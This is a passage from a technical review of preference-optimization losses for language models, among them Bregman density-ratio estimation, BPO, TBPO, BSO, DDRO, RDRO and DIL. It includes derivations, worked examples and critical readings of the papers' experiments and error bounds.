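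We need no second dataset, because reversing the records provides it. The unknown term in the loss is the average of h′(R)·R_data over observed records. Multiplying by R_data turns the probability of each observed outcome into the probability of the opposite outcome. The term is therefore an average over reversed records, and reversing a record turns R into 1/R. So the average of h′(R)·R_data equals the average of h′(1/R), and the loss for one record is

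h′(R)·R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

The data ratio no longer appears, and with a suitable h the loss becomes log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss. Other choices of h reproduce older estimators. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, uses a KL-type error, and LSIF, least-squares importance fitting, uses the squared error. Basu's power divergence connects the two through a parameter λ, giving KLIEP at λ = 0 and LSIF at λ = 1. Kim and colleagues propose a scaled version that divides h by s(λ + 1). With s = 4, its initial gradient is the same size as DPO's for every λ.

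Changing the function h affects only how we estimate the best policy, unlike changing the f in an f-divergence penalty, which changes the best policy itself. The two functions can be combined, since any penalty that allows a DPO-style loss also provides a model ratio.

### How each loss weights the records

For every h, the gradient on a record has the same form as DPO's, with a weight W(R) in place of σ(−m). The table gives this weight for each method. The numbers in the last two rows use λ = 0.5, and those in the last row also use s = 4.

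| Method | h(R) | Loss for one record | W(R) | W(0.1) | W(1) | W(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | ½[R·log R − (1+R)·log(1+R)] | log(1+R) | R/(1+R) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| KLIEP | R·log R − R | R + log R | 1 + R | 1.10 | 2.00 | 11.0 |
| LSIF | (R−1)² | R² − 2/R | 2R² + 2/R | 20.0 | 4.00 | 200 |
| Basu's power | (R^(1+λ) − R)/λ | R^(λ+1) − ((λ+1)/λ)·R^(−λ) | (λ+1)·(R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ)) | 4.79 | 3.00 | 47.9 |
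| Scaled Basu | (R^(1+λ) − R)/(sλ(λ+1)) | R^(λ+1)/(s(λ+1)) − R^(−λ)/(sλ) | (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/s | 0.80 | 0.50 | 7.98 |

In every row, the weight at R = 10 is ten times the weight at R = 0.1, because the general formula for the weight implies that W(R) = R·W(1/R) for any h. When the model has the correct odds for a pair, the less common outcome's larger weight therefore exactly balances its lower frequency. For A and B, the less common outcome has 2.718 times the weight of the other under every loss in the table. All the losses thus have the same solution when the policy can fit every pair and the data show both outcomes in the right proportions.

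A loss without this property has a different solution. Kim and colleagues criticise a simplified version of f-PO on these grounds, because it applies a convex function directly to the predicted probability σ(m). With one of its recommended functions, u ↦ (u − 1)·log u, the best prediction for B against A is 0.637 instead of 0.731, so the estimated reward difference is 0.56 instead of 1. IPO also deliberately changes the target, replacing the logistic loss with a squared one to keep margins from growing without limit.

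When the policy can't fit every pair, the choice of h affects the result. LSIF gives very large weights to records that contradict a confident prediction. This can correct serious mistakes quickly, but a few mislabelled records can also dominate an update. DPO's weight never exceeds 1. For records that the model already ranks correctly with confidence, DPO's weight is close to 0, KLIEP's is about 1, and LSIF's grows as R shrinks.

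This continued push is risky when people judge each pair only once. A single label looks like a preference probability of 100%, so no positive R minimizes any of these losses for that record. Under DPO, the weight decreases as R shrinks and the loss can't go below zero, but the KLIEP loss, R + log R, goes to negative infinity. If the data contained both outcomes for the pair, the reversed records would prevent this, because their loss contains 1/R. Kim and colleagues sometimes saw very large gradients at small ratios, which they stopped in their dialogue experiments by clipping R at 0.01.

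### Does a different loss give a better model?

Kim and colleagues first tested BPO on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, using Pythia 2.8B, a language model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on 161,000 preferred responses to obtain the reference policy, then trained for one epoch with each loss at β = 0.1. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses and with the reference policy's. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The researchers used predictive entropy to measure the diversity of the text.

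| Training | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against reference policy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | 33.5 | – | 3.508 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.901 |
| LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.908 |
| Basu's power | 51.0 | 75.5 | 2.803 |
| Scaled Basu | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.010 |

Scaled Basu had a higher win rate than DPO and lost less of the reference policy's diversity. By contrast, changing DPO's penalty to chi-squared raised the win rate to 53.5% but reduced entropy to 2.369. Changing it to forward KL kept entropy at 3.354 but gave a win rate of only 34.5%. With the forward-KL penalty, replacing the logistic loss with scaled Basu raised the win rate to 39.5%.

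These differences are less certain than they look. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as large as 5 percentage points. The 57.0% win rate was also the highest among eight settings of λ, the lowest of which was 46.0%.

Losses that differ only in scale had different win rates, which is another reason for caution. At λ = 0, scaled Basu is the KLIEP loss divided by 4, but its win rate was 53.5%, compared with 48.5% for KLIEP. At λ = 1, it is the LSIF loss divided by 8, and its win rate was 56.5%, compared with 50.5% for LSIF. The convex function can't explain these gaps, because multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the relative weights of the records. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to better-scaled gradients. But their optimizer, RMSprop, divides updates by the recent size of the gradient, which should remove most of the effect of a constant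 factor, so noise may also have contributed. Scale clearly mattered at higher values of λ, though, since training without scaling failed at every setting from 1.2 to 3.

A second test used GPT-J, a 2021 model, to summarize Reddit posts. BPO's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries 61.0% of the time, compared with 47.0% for DPO, again on 100 examples. This run used λ = −0.5, which makes the weight √R/2. Near R = 1 this is almost the same as DPO's weight, so it would be surprising if the weighting alone caused such a large improvement.

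The most prominent result is from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released in 2024. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, the BPO model won 55.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, after an adjustment for response length. DPO scored 48.2% and SimPO, another method for learning from comparisons, scored 53.7%. But this BPO model used SimPO's ratio, which divides log probabilities by response length and leaves out the reference policy. The result therefore supports the choice of loss, but it isn't evidence about estimating π/π_ref. A test on Mistral 7B, from 2023, is more relevant because it kept DPO's ratio. The adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 19.1%.

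All of these models are small and old by current standards, and a later comparison was less favourable to BPO. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares BPO with DPO on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using its own implementation of BPO because no released code was available. On Llama 3 8B, BPO averaged 65.7 and DPO 66.2. On Mistral 7B, BPO averaged 58.3 and DPO 59.3. These benchmarks don't measure whether people like the responses, so the results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they do suggest that BPO's advantage depends on the task or the implementation.

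### One ratio for each token

A single label for two long responses doesn't show which parts made one better. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), which fits a ratio at each position. It assumes a Bradley–Terry model in which, at each position t, the preferred response's next token beats the other response's next token, each given the preceding text in its own response.

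The normaliser no longer cancels. After the first position, the two responses usually have different preceding text, and each preceding text has its own normaliser. The model ratio at position t therefore includes a correction,

w_t = Z(text before the token in y_l) / Z(text before the token in y_w),

where each Z also includes the prompt. A small network can learn to predict log Z, an approach called TBPO-Q. A variant called TBPO-A scores tokens by their advantage over the average next token, and this replaces the normalisers with KL divergences that are easier to estimate.

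TBPO needs a strong assumption to connect labels for whole responses with preferences between tokens. It treats the probability of preferring one response as the product of the token-level probabilities. This can't be literally true, because the probabilities of preferring each response should add up to 100%. With two positions and a 60% preference at each, they are 36% and 16%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the approach as a surrogate for the original problem, which is fairer than calling it a proof of optimality for whole responses. TBPO also uses only as many positions as the shorter response has, so the end of the longer one doesn't contribute to the loss.

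TBPO nonetheless outperformed DPO on benchmarks. On Llama 3 8B, TBPO-A averaged 70.5, compared with 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for the best earlier token-level method. On Mistral 7B, TBPO-Q averaged 61.0, compared with 59.3 for DPO. Setting every correction w_t to 1 reduced the Llama score to 68.4, so the correction accounted for about half of the improvement over DPO. Swapping the labels of 10% of the pairs reduced the TBPO-A score to 67.6. Training took 2 hours 38 minutes with TBPO-A and 1 hour 52 minutes with DPO on the same hardware.

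*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) applies Bregman estimation to separate turns of an agent's work, but it estimates the ratio of the preferred-response distribution to the reference policy.

### Safety labels in the ratio

People sometimes prefer a harmful response because it is more helpful. Many of the same researchers, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, add separate safety labels to deal with this. They subtract a penalty K from the reward of every unsafe response. Let s be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The model ratio then becomes

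R = exp(−m) · exp(−K·(s_w − s_l)),

and the Bregman losses apply as before. With the logistic function, this gives the loss of an earlier method called SafeDPO. SafeDPO's creators had added its safety margin as a heuristic, but here the margin follows from the penalised reward.

In the running example, suppose response C is unsafe and K = 3. Its reward falls from 2 to −1, and at β = 1 its probability under the best policy falls from 0.318 to 0.023. The odds between A and B don't change.

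Large values of K make training unstable, so the practical version of Bregman safety optimization (BSO) changes the data first. It swaps the labels if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. Training then uses a moderate K, which requires a safe response to beat an unsafe one by a margin. The proof that BSO recovers the best safe policy assumes unmodified helpfulness labels, so it doesn't cover this version. Dropping pairs may also remove the only records that contain certain unsafe responses, in which case no term in the loss directly lowers their probability.

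The experiments used about 27,000 training records and two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Separate models scored the responses for helpfulness and harm. BSO did better than SafeDPO and three other baselines on the two measures together, for both Qwen and Llama. The best settings for the Qwen model were K = 30 and λ = 0.2. Both measures fell sharply once λ reached 0.6, and increasing K to 40 or more also made the results worse.

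The weight formula helps explain this sensitivity. At the start of training, a pair with a safe preferred response and an unsafe alternative has R = exp(30). At λ = 0.2 its weight is about 10^15, while a pair with equal safety labels has a weight of 0.5, so the safety pair would dominate any update that included it. Nguyen and colleagues limit the overall size of the gradient, which keeps the step finite but doesn't restore the influence of the other pairs. Under the logistic loss, the same safety pair would have a weight of almost exactly 1.

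## Can the ratio be estimated without a model of preferences?

DPO needs a link function to turn people's choices into reward differences. Other methods avoid this by targeting p+, the distribution of responses that people labelled good. We can estimate the ratio p+/π_ref from samples without assuming anything about how people choose. However, p+ isn't the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty. It often stays much closer to the reference policy, and it reproduces people's mistakes.

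### The winner distribution

Suppose the reference policy writes a response and a person labels it good or bad. Let P(good|x,y) be the chance that response y gets a good label, and let P(good|x) be the average of this chance over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of good responses:

p+(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y) / P(good|x).

The density ratio p+/π_ref is therefore P(good|x,y)/P(good|x). A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/P(good|x). If people label 40% of the responses to x good, no response can be more than 2.5 times as likely under p+ as under π_ref.

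*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution as the target for models that learn mathematics from right and wrong answers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) replaces the right-or-wrong label with written feedback. The model learns which responses go with which feedback, and users then ask it for a response that would earn praise.

For paired comparisons, suppose the reference policy draws both responses independently. A response y can win as the first draw or as the second, and these two cases are equally likely. Adding them gives

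p+(y|x) = 2 · π_ref(y|x) · h(x,y),

where h is the chance that y beats a random response from the reference policy. (If both draws are the same response, we count half a win.) Since h is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds 2. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, treat the more general case of k responses ranked by a hidden score. The ratio for the top-ranked response is k·F^(k−1), where F is the share of responses with a lower score, so picking the best of four raises the limit to 4.

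In the running example, C beats A 88% of the time and B 73%, so its chance of beating a random response is 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.783.

| Response | Reference probability | Chance of beating a random response | p+/π_ref | p+ | Best policy under KL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.74 | 0.369 | 0.215 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.592 | 1.18 | 0.474 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.783 | 1.57 | 0.157 | 0.318 |

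The average reward is 0.79 under p+, compared with 0.6 under the reference policy and 1.10 under the best policy at β = 1. No other β would make the two targets agree, because the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are equal. The KL formula therefore gives equal gaps in the log ratio, but under p+ these gaps are 0.47 and 0.28.

A stronger preference for C would make little difference. If people always chose C when it was offered, its probability under p+ would be 0.19, the chance that at least one of two draws is C. When there are many possible responses and people always pick the better one, the KL divergence of p+ from the reference is log 2 − ½, or about 0.19, however large the rewards are.

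### What consistency means here

A method is statistically consistent if its policy converges to the target as data grows. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, point out that DPO loses this guarantee when the Bradley–Terry model is false. They give the example of a cycle that no set of rewards can produce, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with the same probability.

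The winner distribution, p+, exists even when preferences form a cycle, but it isn't very informative about this cycle. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, each beats a random response half the time, so p+ equals the reference policy. DPO fits equal rewards to the same data and also returns the reference policy. The two targets can differ when the reference probabilities are unequal, but removing the preference model doesn't by itself resolve conflicting preferences.

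Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the good responses is also consistent for p+ if the model is flexible enough, and it needs neither bad responses nor a density ratio. The argument for ratio methods therefore depends on how well they use limited data, especially the bad responses that supervised fine-tuning ignores.

### Direct density ratio optimization

Higuchi and Suzuki's method, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), learns from separate good and bad examples. It treats the reference policy as the mixture described earlier, π_ref = α·p+ + (1−α)·p−, and assumes the same share α of good responses for every prompt. If the policy π equalled p+, the distribution of bad responses would have to be (π_ref − απ)/(1−α). Dividing this by π gives the model's estimate of the ratio p−/p+:

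g = (π_ref/π − α) / (1−α).

DDRO fits g to the true ratio by Bregman estimation, using samples from p+ and p−. Higuchi and Suzuki use the logistic version, whose loss is the average of log(1 + g) over good responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over bad ones.

The loss is easier to interpret at α = ½. Apart from constants, a good response contributes −log w and a bad one contributes −log(2 − w), where w = π/π_ref. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second fits the implied distribution of bad responses to the actual bad responses, which lowers their probability under π. Chen, Zheng and colleagues reach the same loss at α = ½ by fitting both distributions with maximum likelihood.

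The term for bad responses can make training unstable. Its gradient is the gradient of log π multiplied by w/(2 − w). This coefficient is 1 at the start of training, 19 at w = 1.9 and 199 at w = 1.99, and the loss is undefined above 2. A 500-token response reaches this limit if each token becomes 0.14% more probable. An update that favours good responses can easily raise the probability of a similar bad response by this much.

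Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient during training and stopped them by applying log σ to each logarithm in the loss. At α = ½, the terms become −log(2 + w) for good responses and −log(4 − w) for bad ones. The coefficient for bad responses is now w/(4 − w), which stays below 1 as w approaches 2.

This fix also changes the policy that the method converges to. Suppose the true ratio p+/π_ref is between 2/3 and 4/3 for every response. Setting the derivative of the modified loss to zero gives w = 3·(p+/π_ref) − 2, so each estimated ratio is three times as far from 1 as the true ratio. For example, true ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 become 1.6 and 0.4. More data would only bring the estimates closer to these wrong values. The consistency theorem for DDRO covers the original loss, not the modified one.

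DDRO's objective also includes a KL penalty, but Higuchi and Suzuki left it out of the gradient to keep training stable.

Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B, all from 2023. The first dataset came from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated responses, and had separate good and bad examples. They compared DDRO with binary classifier optimization (BCO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses. On LLaMA 7B, DDRO solved 9.9% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 8.2% for BCO and 5.9% for KTO. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judged the responses, KTO won 66–74% of comparisons across the models and DDRO won 53–60%. KTO led by about 14 points, though Higuchi and Suzuki call its advantage slight. AlpacaEval was the only one of the five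 benchmarks that directly measured preference.

On a paired dataset split into separate examples, DDRO's AlpacaEval win rates were 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's. The other scores differed by less than 2 points, and many were uninformative. For example, the Pythia models scored about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gives 25%.

### Relative density ratio optimization

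In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues keep the mixture assumption but estimate p+/π_ref instead of p−/p+. The ratio p−/p+ has no upper limit, because some bad responses may almost never get a good label. Under the mixture assumption, p+/π_ref is at most 1/α. Their method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), fits the policy's ratio w to it with the logistic loss:

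- for a good response, (1 + α)·log(1 + w) − log w;
- for a bad response, (1 − α)·log(1 + w).

The gradient coefficient is (1 + α)·w/(1 + w) − 1 for a good response and (1 − α)·w/(1 + w) for a bad one. Both stay between −1 and 1 for any w. The coefficient for a good response reaches zero at w = 1/α, so training stops raising its probability there. Takahashi and colleagues therefore use α instead of a KL penalty to control the distance from the reference.

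The next table compares the losses at α = ½. A negative coefficient raises a response's probability.

| Loss | Good response, w = 1 | Good response, w = 1.9 | Bad response, w = 1 | Bad response, w = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRO, original | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 19.0 |
| DDRO, modified | −0.33 | −0.49 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| RDRO | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In the running example, C wins 78.3% of the comparisons it appears in. At C's true ratio of 1.57, the RDRO coefficient is −0.085 when C wins and 0.305 when it loses. Weighted by how often C wins and loses, these are −0.066 and 0.066, so they cancel.

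Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One dataset, UF-G, had 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with one response for each prompt. The other, MIX-14K, had 6,750 of each, with one good and one bad for each prompt. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent, averaged over three runs.

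| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K, as pairs | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
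| MIX-14K, as pairs | SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

RDRO was clearly better than DDRO on UF-G with the Llama models, but about equal to it on MIX-14K. DPO and SimPO did better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models, so neither kind of data had a consistent advantage.

KTO lost much of its lead from Higuchi and Suzuki's AlpacaEval results in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DDRO, while Takahashi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method. The two studies also used different models and datasets, but the choice of learning rate may matter as much as the choice of loss.

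Takahashi and colleagues found that on Llama 8B, the modified DDRO loss moved both good and bad responses far from the reference policy, while RDRO made smaller changes. This fits the calculation above, in which the modified loss exaggerates every ratio.

### What do the error bounds guarantee?

Both papers bound the same error, the average of (π − p+)² under p+, where π is the trained policy. With N good and M bad examples, the bounds are:

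| Method | Factor | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| DDRO | 2(1−α)² / (α²·m²·μ) | misfit + 4C′·(R_N + R_M) |
| RDRO | 2 / (α·μ) | misfit + 4C·(α·R_N + (1−α)·R_M) |

The misfit is the smallest loss the model can reach, and it is zero if the model can represent p+. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the set of possible policies can fit random signs on N examples. It usually shrinks like 1/√N. μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the Bregman function. C and C′ bound how fast the loss can change with the ratio. C′ grows with the largest value of p−/p+, whereas C depends only on 1/α.

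The main difference is that the DDRO bound depends on m, the smallest positive probability that p+ gives to any response. There were more than 10^112 possible 24-token story continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' work. If p+ gives all of them some probability, at least one must have a probability below 10^−112, so 1/m² is larger than 10^224 and no dataset could make the bound useful. RDRO's proof removes m, which is a large formal improvement.

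Even so, a small squared error in probabilities is weak evidence that a language model is good. Suppose p+ spreads its probability evenly over a million good responses, and the trained policy does the same over a million bad ones. The policy never gives a good response, yet its squared error is only 10^−12.

RDRO's proof contains a more useful measure, the average squared error in the ratio under the reference policy, which Takahashi and colleagues bound before converting the error to probabilities. Suppose that in the same example the reference gives all two million responses equal probability. The true ratios are 2 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, and the trained policy reverses these values, so the squared error in the ratio is 4. Half the square root of this error is an upper limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two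 policies give to any set of responses. Here the limit is 1, which correctly allows for complete failure. The proof then multiplies by π_ref² inside the average, using only the fact that π_ref is at most 1, and this makes the error tiny even though the policy has failed.

The RDRO theorem also needs stronger conditions than it states. The logistic function's curvature is 1/(w(1 + w)), which approaches zero as w grows. So μ is positive only if the trained policy's ratios are bounded, and bounding the true ratios doesn't ensure this. The proof also bounds how fast the loss changes with the ratio π/π_ref, but then uses the complexity of the set of probabilities π. The standard argument uses the complexity of the set of ratios, which can be far larger because dividing by a tiny π_ref magnifies differences. The method can still be consistent if the ratios are suitably bounded, but the size of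 the stated bound isn't reliable.

### Is the share of good responses constant?

If the reference policy draws both responses in every pair, exactly half the responses to each prompt are winners, because each pair has one winner and one loser. The mixture assumption then holds regardless of the prompt's difficulty.

A constant share is implausible for separate labels, because a model may answer almost every simple factual question well and fail almost every difficult proof. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a method for choosing training prompts, estimates the success rate separately for each prompt and allows for rates near zero or one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also estimate the share for each prompt, using several sampled answers, and skip prompts where all the answers were right or all were wrong. They can do this because a program can easily check new answers in their setting. An offline dataset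 with one human label for each prompt doesn't provide enough information to estimate each prompt's share directly.

To see the effect of a wrong share, suppose the chances of a good label for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The reference policy's share of good responses is 0.38, and p+ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.263, 0.526 and 0.211. If RDRO instead uses the share over the whole dataset, say 0.5, minimising its loss separately for each response gives ratios of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. These average 0.76 under the reference policy, but any policy's ratios must average 1. The best policy RDRO can reach gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.235, 0.520 and 0.245.

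The ranking of the ratios is still correct and the error is modest, but more data won't remove it, so RDRO is not consistent for p+ when the share varies. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the share probably varies in their datasets. They reply that RDRO did well anyway, that its results changed little across the values of α they tried, and that their bound stays finite for any α. The first two points are useful practical evidence, but the third doesn't help because the bound assumes a constant share.

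The datasets also conflict with the mixture assumption in another way. UltraFeedback's responses came from various other models, so mixing the good and bad examples doesn't give the reference policy of the model being trained. Higuchi and Suzuki's paired dataset also kept the best of four responses and a random one of the others, so the best responses make up half of the records instead of a quarter. RDRO can still learn from such data what distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Without the constraint that probabilities sum to one, its solution would be π_ref multiplied by p+/(αp+ + (1−α)p−), where p+ and p− are the dataset's distributions of good and bad responses. This is a sensible reweighting, but the result isn't p+.

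### Imitating the preferred responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, reach p+ from a different starting point. They want the policy to imitate the preferred responses by minimising KL(π‖p+). Adding and subtracting log π_ref turns this into maximising

average under π of log(p+/π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the usual objective with β = 1 and log(p+/π_ref) as the reward. The normaliser is 1 because multiplying π_ref by p+/π_ref gives exactly p+. Direct imitation learning (DIL) sets the policy's ratio w equal to the ratio it has to estimate, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

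Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(p+‖π). Both divergences have the same minimum with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Otherwise, fine-tuning tends to spread probability over all the examples, while minimising KL(π‖p+) tends to concentrate it on some of the most likely ones. DIL doesn't minimise KL(π‖p+) directly. It uses the least-squares Bregman loss by default, so its result can differ from both when the model can't represent p+.

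The least-squares loss is the average of ½w² over reference samples minus the average of w over preferred responses. The learner could generate reference samples without any new labels. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses instead, because they want to lower the probability of those responses and found that this worked well. For one pair, the loss is

½·w(x, y_l)² − w(x, y_w).

Because the rejected responses come from p−, this substitution moves the minimum of each response's loss from w = p+/π_ref to w = p+/p−. In the running example, p+/p− is 0.59 for A, 1.45 for B and 3.60 for C. Multiplying these ratios by the reference probabilities gives a total of 1.23 rather than 1, so no policy can have all three. The policy that minimises the loss has probabilities of 0.210, 0.478 and 0.312.

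This is much closer to the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 1 (0.215, 0.467 and 0.318) than to p+, because under the Bradley–Terry model p+/p− rises with reward almost as fast as exp(r). The ratio is the odds of beating a random response, and in this example it grows by a factor of 2.48 per point of reward, compared with 2.72 for exp(r). The substitution that invalidates the imitation argument may therefore produce a policy with a higher reward.

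Haldar and colleagues deliberately use the ratio p+/p− and extend it to ranked lists. One version of their method targets π_ref·(p+/p−)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one. Adjusting β can therefore move the policy further from the reference than targeting p+ would. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on rankings of five responses. This version and one based on total variation outperformed an extension of DPO to rankings.

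Xiao and colleagues tested DIL on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows some of the scores, with averages over all six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.1 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 21.8 | 33.0 |
| Mistral 7B | KTO | 36.6 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B | DIL | 32.2 | 35.6 |
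| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | DIL | 49.0 | 40.5 |

DIL avoided DPO's large drops in mathematics scores on both models, but its average score on Mistral was no better than KTO's. Other Bregman functions sometimes did better than least squares. The logistic function, for example, raised Llama's score on a test of multistep reasoning from 42.8 to 47.4.

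Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs. DIL's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries 60.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for DPO. In dialogue, the figures were 65.0% and 59.4%.

These results don't directly test estimates of p+/π_ref, because DIL's implementation averages the log probability over the tokens in a response to avoid favouring long answers. A response of 500 tokens with a ratio of 145 then counts as having a ratio of 1.01. Averaging makes training easier, but the fitted quantity is no longer the density ratio in the derivation.

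### Weighting the turns of an agent

An agent reasons and acts over many turns, and one bad turn can spoil an otherwise sensible attempt. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* adapts DIL to this case with a method called tlm-DRE. The preferred examples are expert attempts, and the rejected ones are the reference policy's own failures. The rejected examples are therefore closer to true reference samples than those in UltraFeedback, although they leave out the reference policy's successes.

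The method multiplies each turn's log ratio by a weight, then adds up the results. The weight is 1 if the geometric mean of the reference policy's token probabilities in that turn is at most 0.9, and 0.2 otherwise. Low confidence is meant to mark the turns where the model still needs training. In one failed attempt, confidence fell at turns 10 and 11, and the first clear mistake came at turn 10.

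These weights bring the expert's unknown probabilities into the loss. The derivation removes them by assuming that the expert produces each turn with probability close to 1. This is hard to defend when a turn includes written reasoning, since an expert could phrase the same thought in many ways. The assumption also leaves a factor of π_ref^0.8 for every confident turn in an expert attempt. For ten such turns of 20 tokens each, with a probability of 0.95 per token, these factors multiply to about 0.0003. As written, the formula would almost remove the preferred attempt from the loss.

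The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The table shows average rewards for Qwen2.5-7B on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
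| tlm-DRE without turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| tlm-DRE | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

Ratio estimation without turn weights did at least as well as DPO in every column. Adding the weights raised scores by only 0.4 to 0.8 points, and the standard deviations between runs were about 0.5 to 1.4 points, so their benefit is uncertain. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources, tlm-DRE with Llama 2 7B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.4% for DPO and 29.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

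## How are explicit weights computed and built into a model?

DPO fits the policy directly and yields the density ratios as a by-product. An older method computes the weights first. It fits a reward model to the comparisons, calculates exp(r/β) for a set of responses from the reference policy, and trains a model on the weighted responses.

### From rewards to training weights

Suppose we have N responses to a prompt, drawn from the reference policy. Response i gets the share

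vᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β).

Weighted likelihood training maximises Σ vᵢ·log π(yᵢ|x), which is supervised fine-tuning with more weight on high-reward responses. It works because the average of w·log π under the reference policy equals the average of log π under the best policy π⋆, and that average is highest when π = π⋆. The alternative is to resample, drawing one of the N responses with probabilities vᵢ and using it as an ordinary training example. This adds some noise but needs no change to the training code.

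Dividing by the sum gives every prompt the same total weight. Without it, a flexible enough model would still reach the right policy for every prompt, but prompts with a large Z(x) would dominate training. If the dataset has only one response per prompt, that response's normalized weight is always 1, whatever its reward, so the weighting has no effect and Z(x) must be obtained another way.

### Errors in the normaliser

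The average of exp(r/β) over N draws is an unbiased estimate of Z. Its relative standard error is √(V/N), where V is the variance of the density ratio under the reference policy. In the running example V is 0.65 at β = 1 and 3.03 at β = 0.5, so ten draws give typical errors of 25% and 55%.

Dividing by this noisy estimate introduces a bias. With ten draws at β = 0.5, C's share averages about 0.45, although its probability under π⋆ is 0.61, mainly because 35% of such batches contain no C. Larger batches reduce the bias, but training on more batches of ten doesn't, because C's average share stays the same.

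At N = 2 and β = 1, resampling chooses between two responses with the same probabilities as a person under the Bradley–Terry model, so its output follows the winner distribution p+, which gives C a probability of 0.157. As N grows, that probability rises towards 0.318, its value under π⋆.

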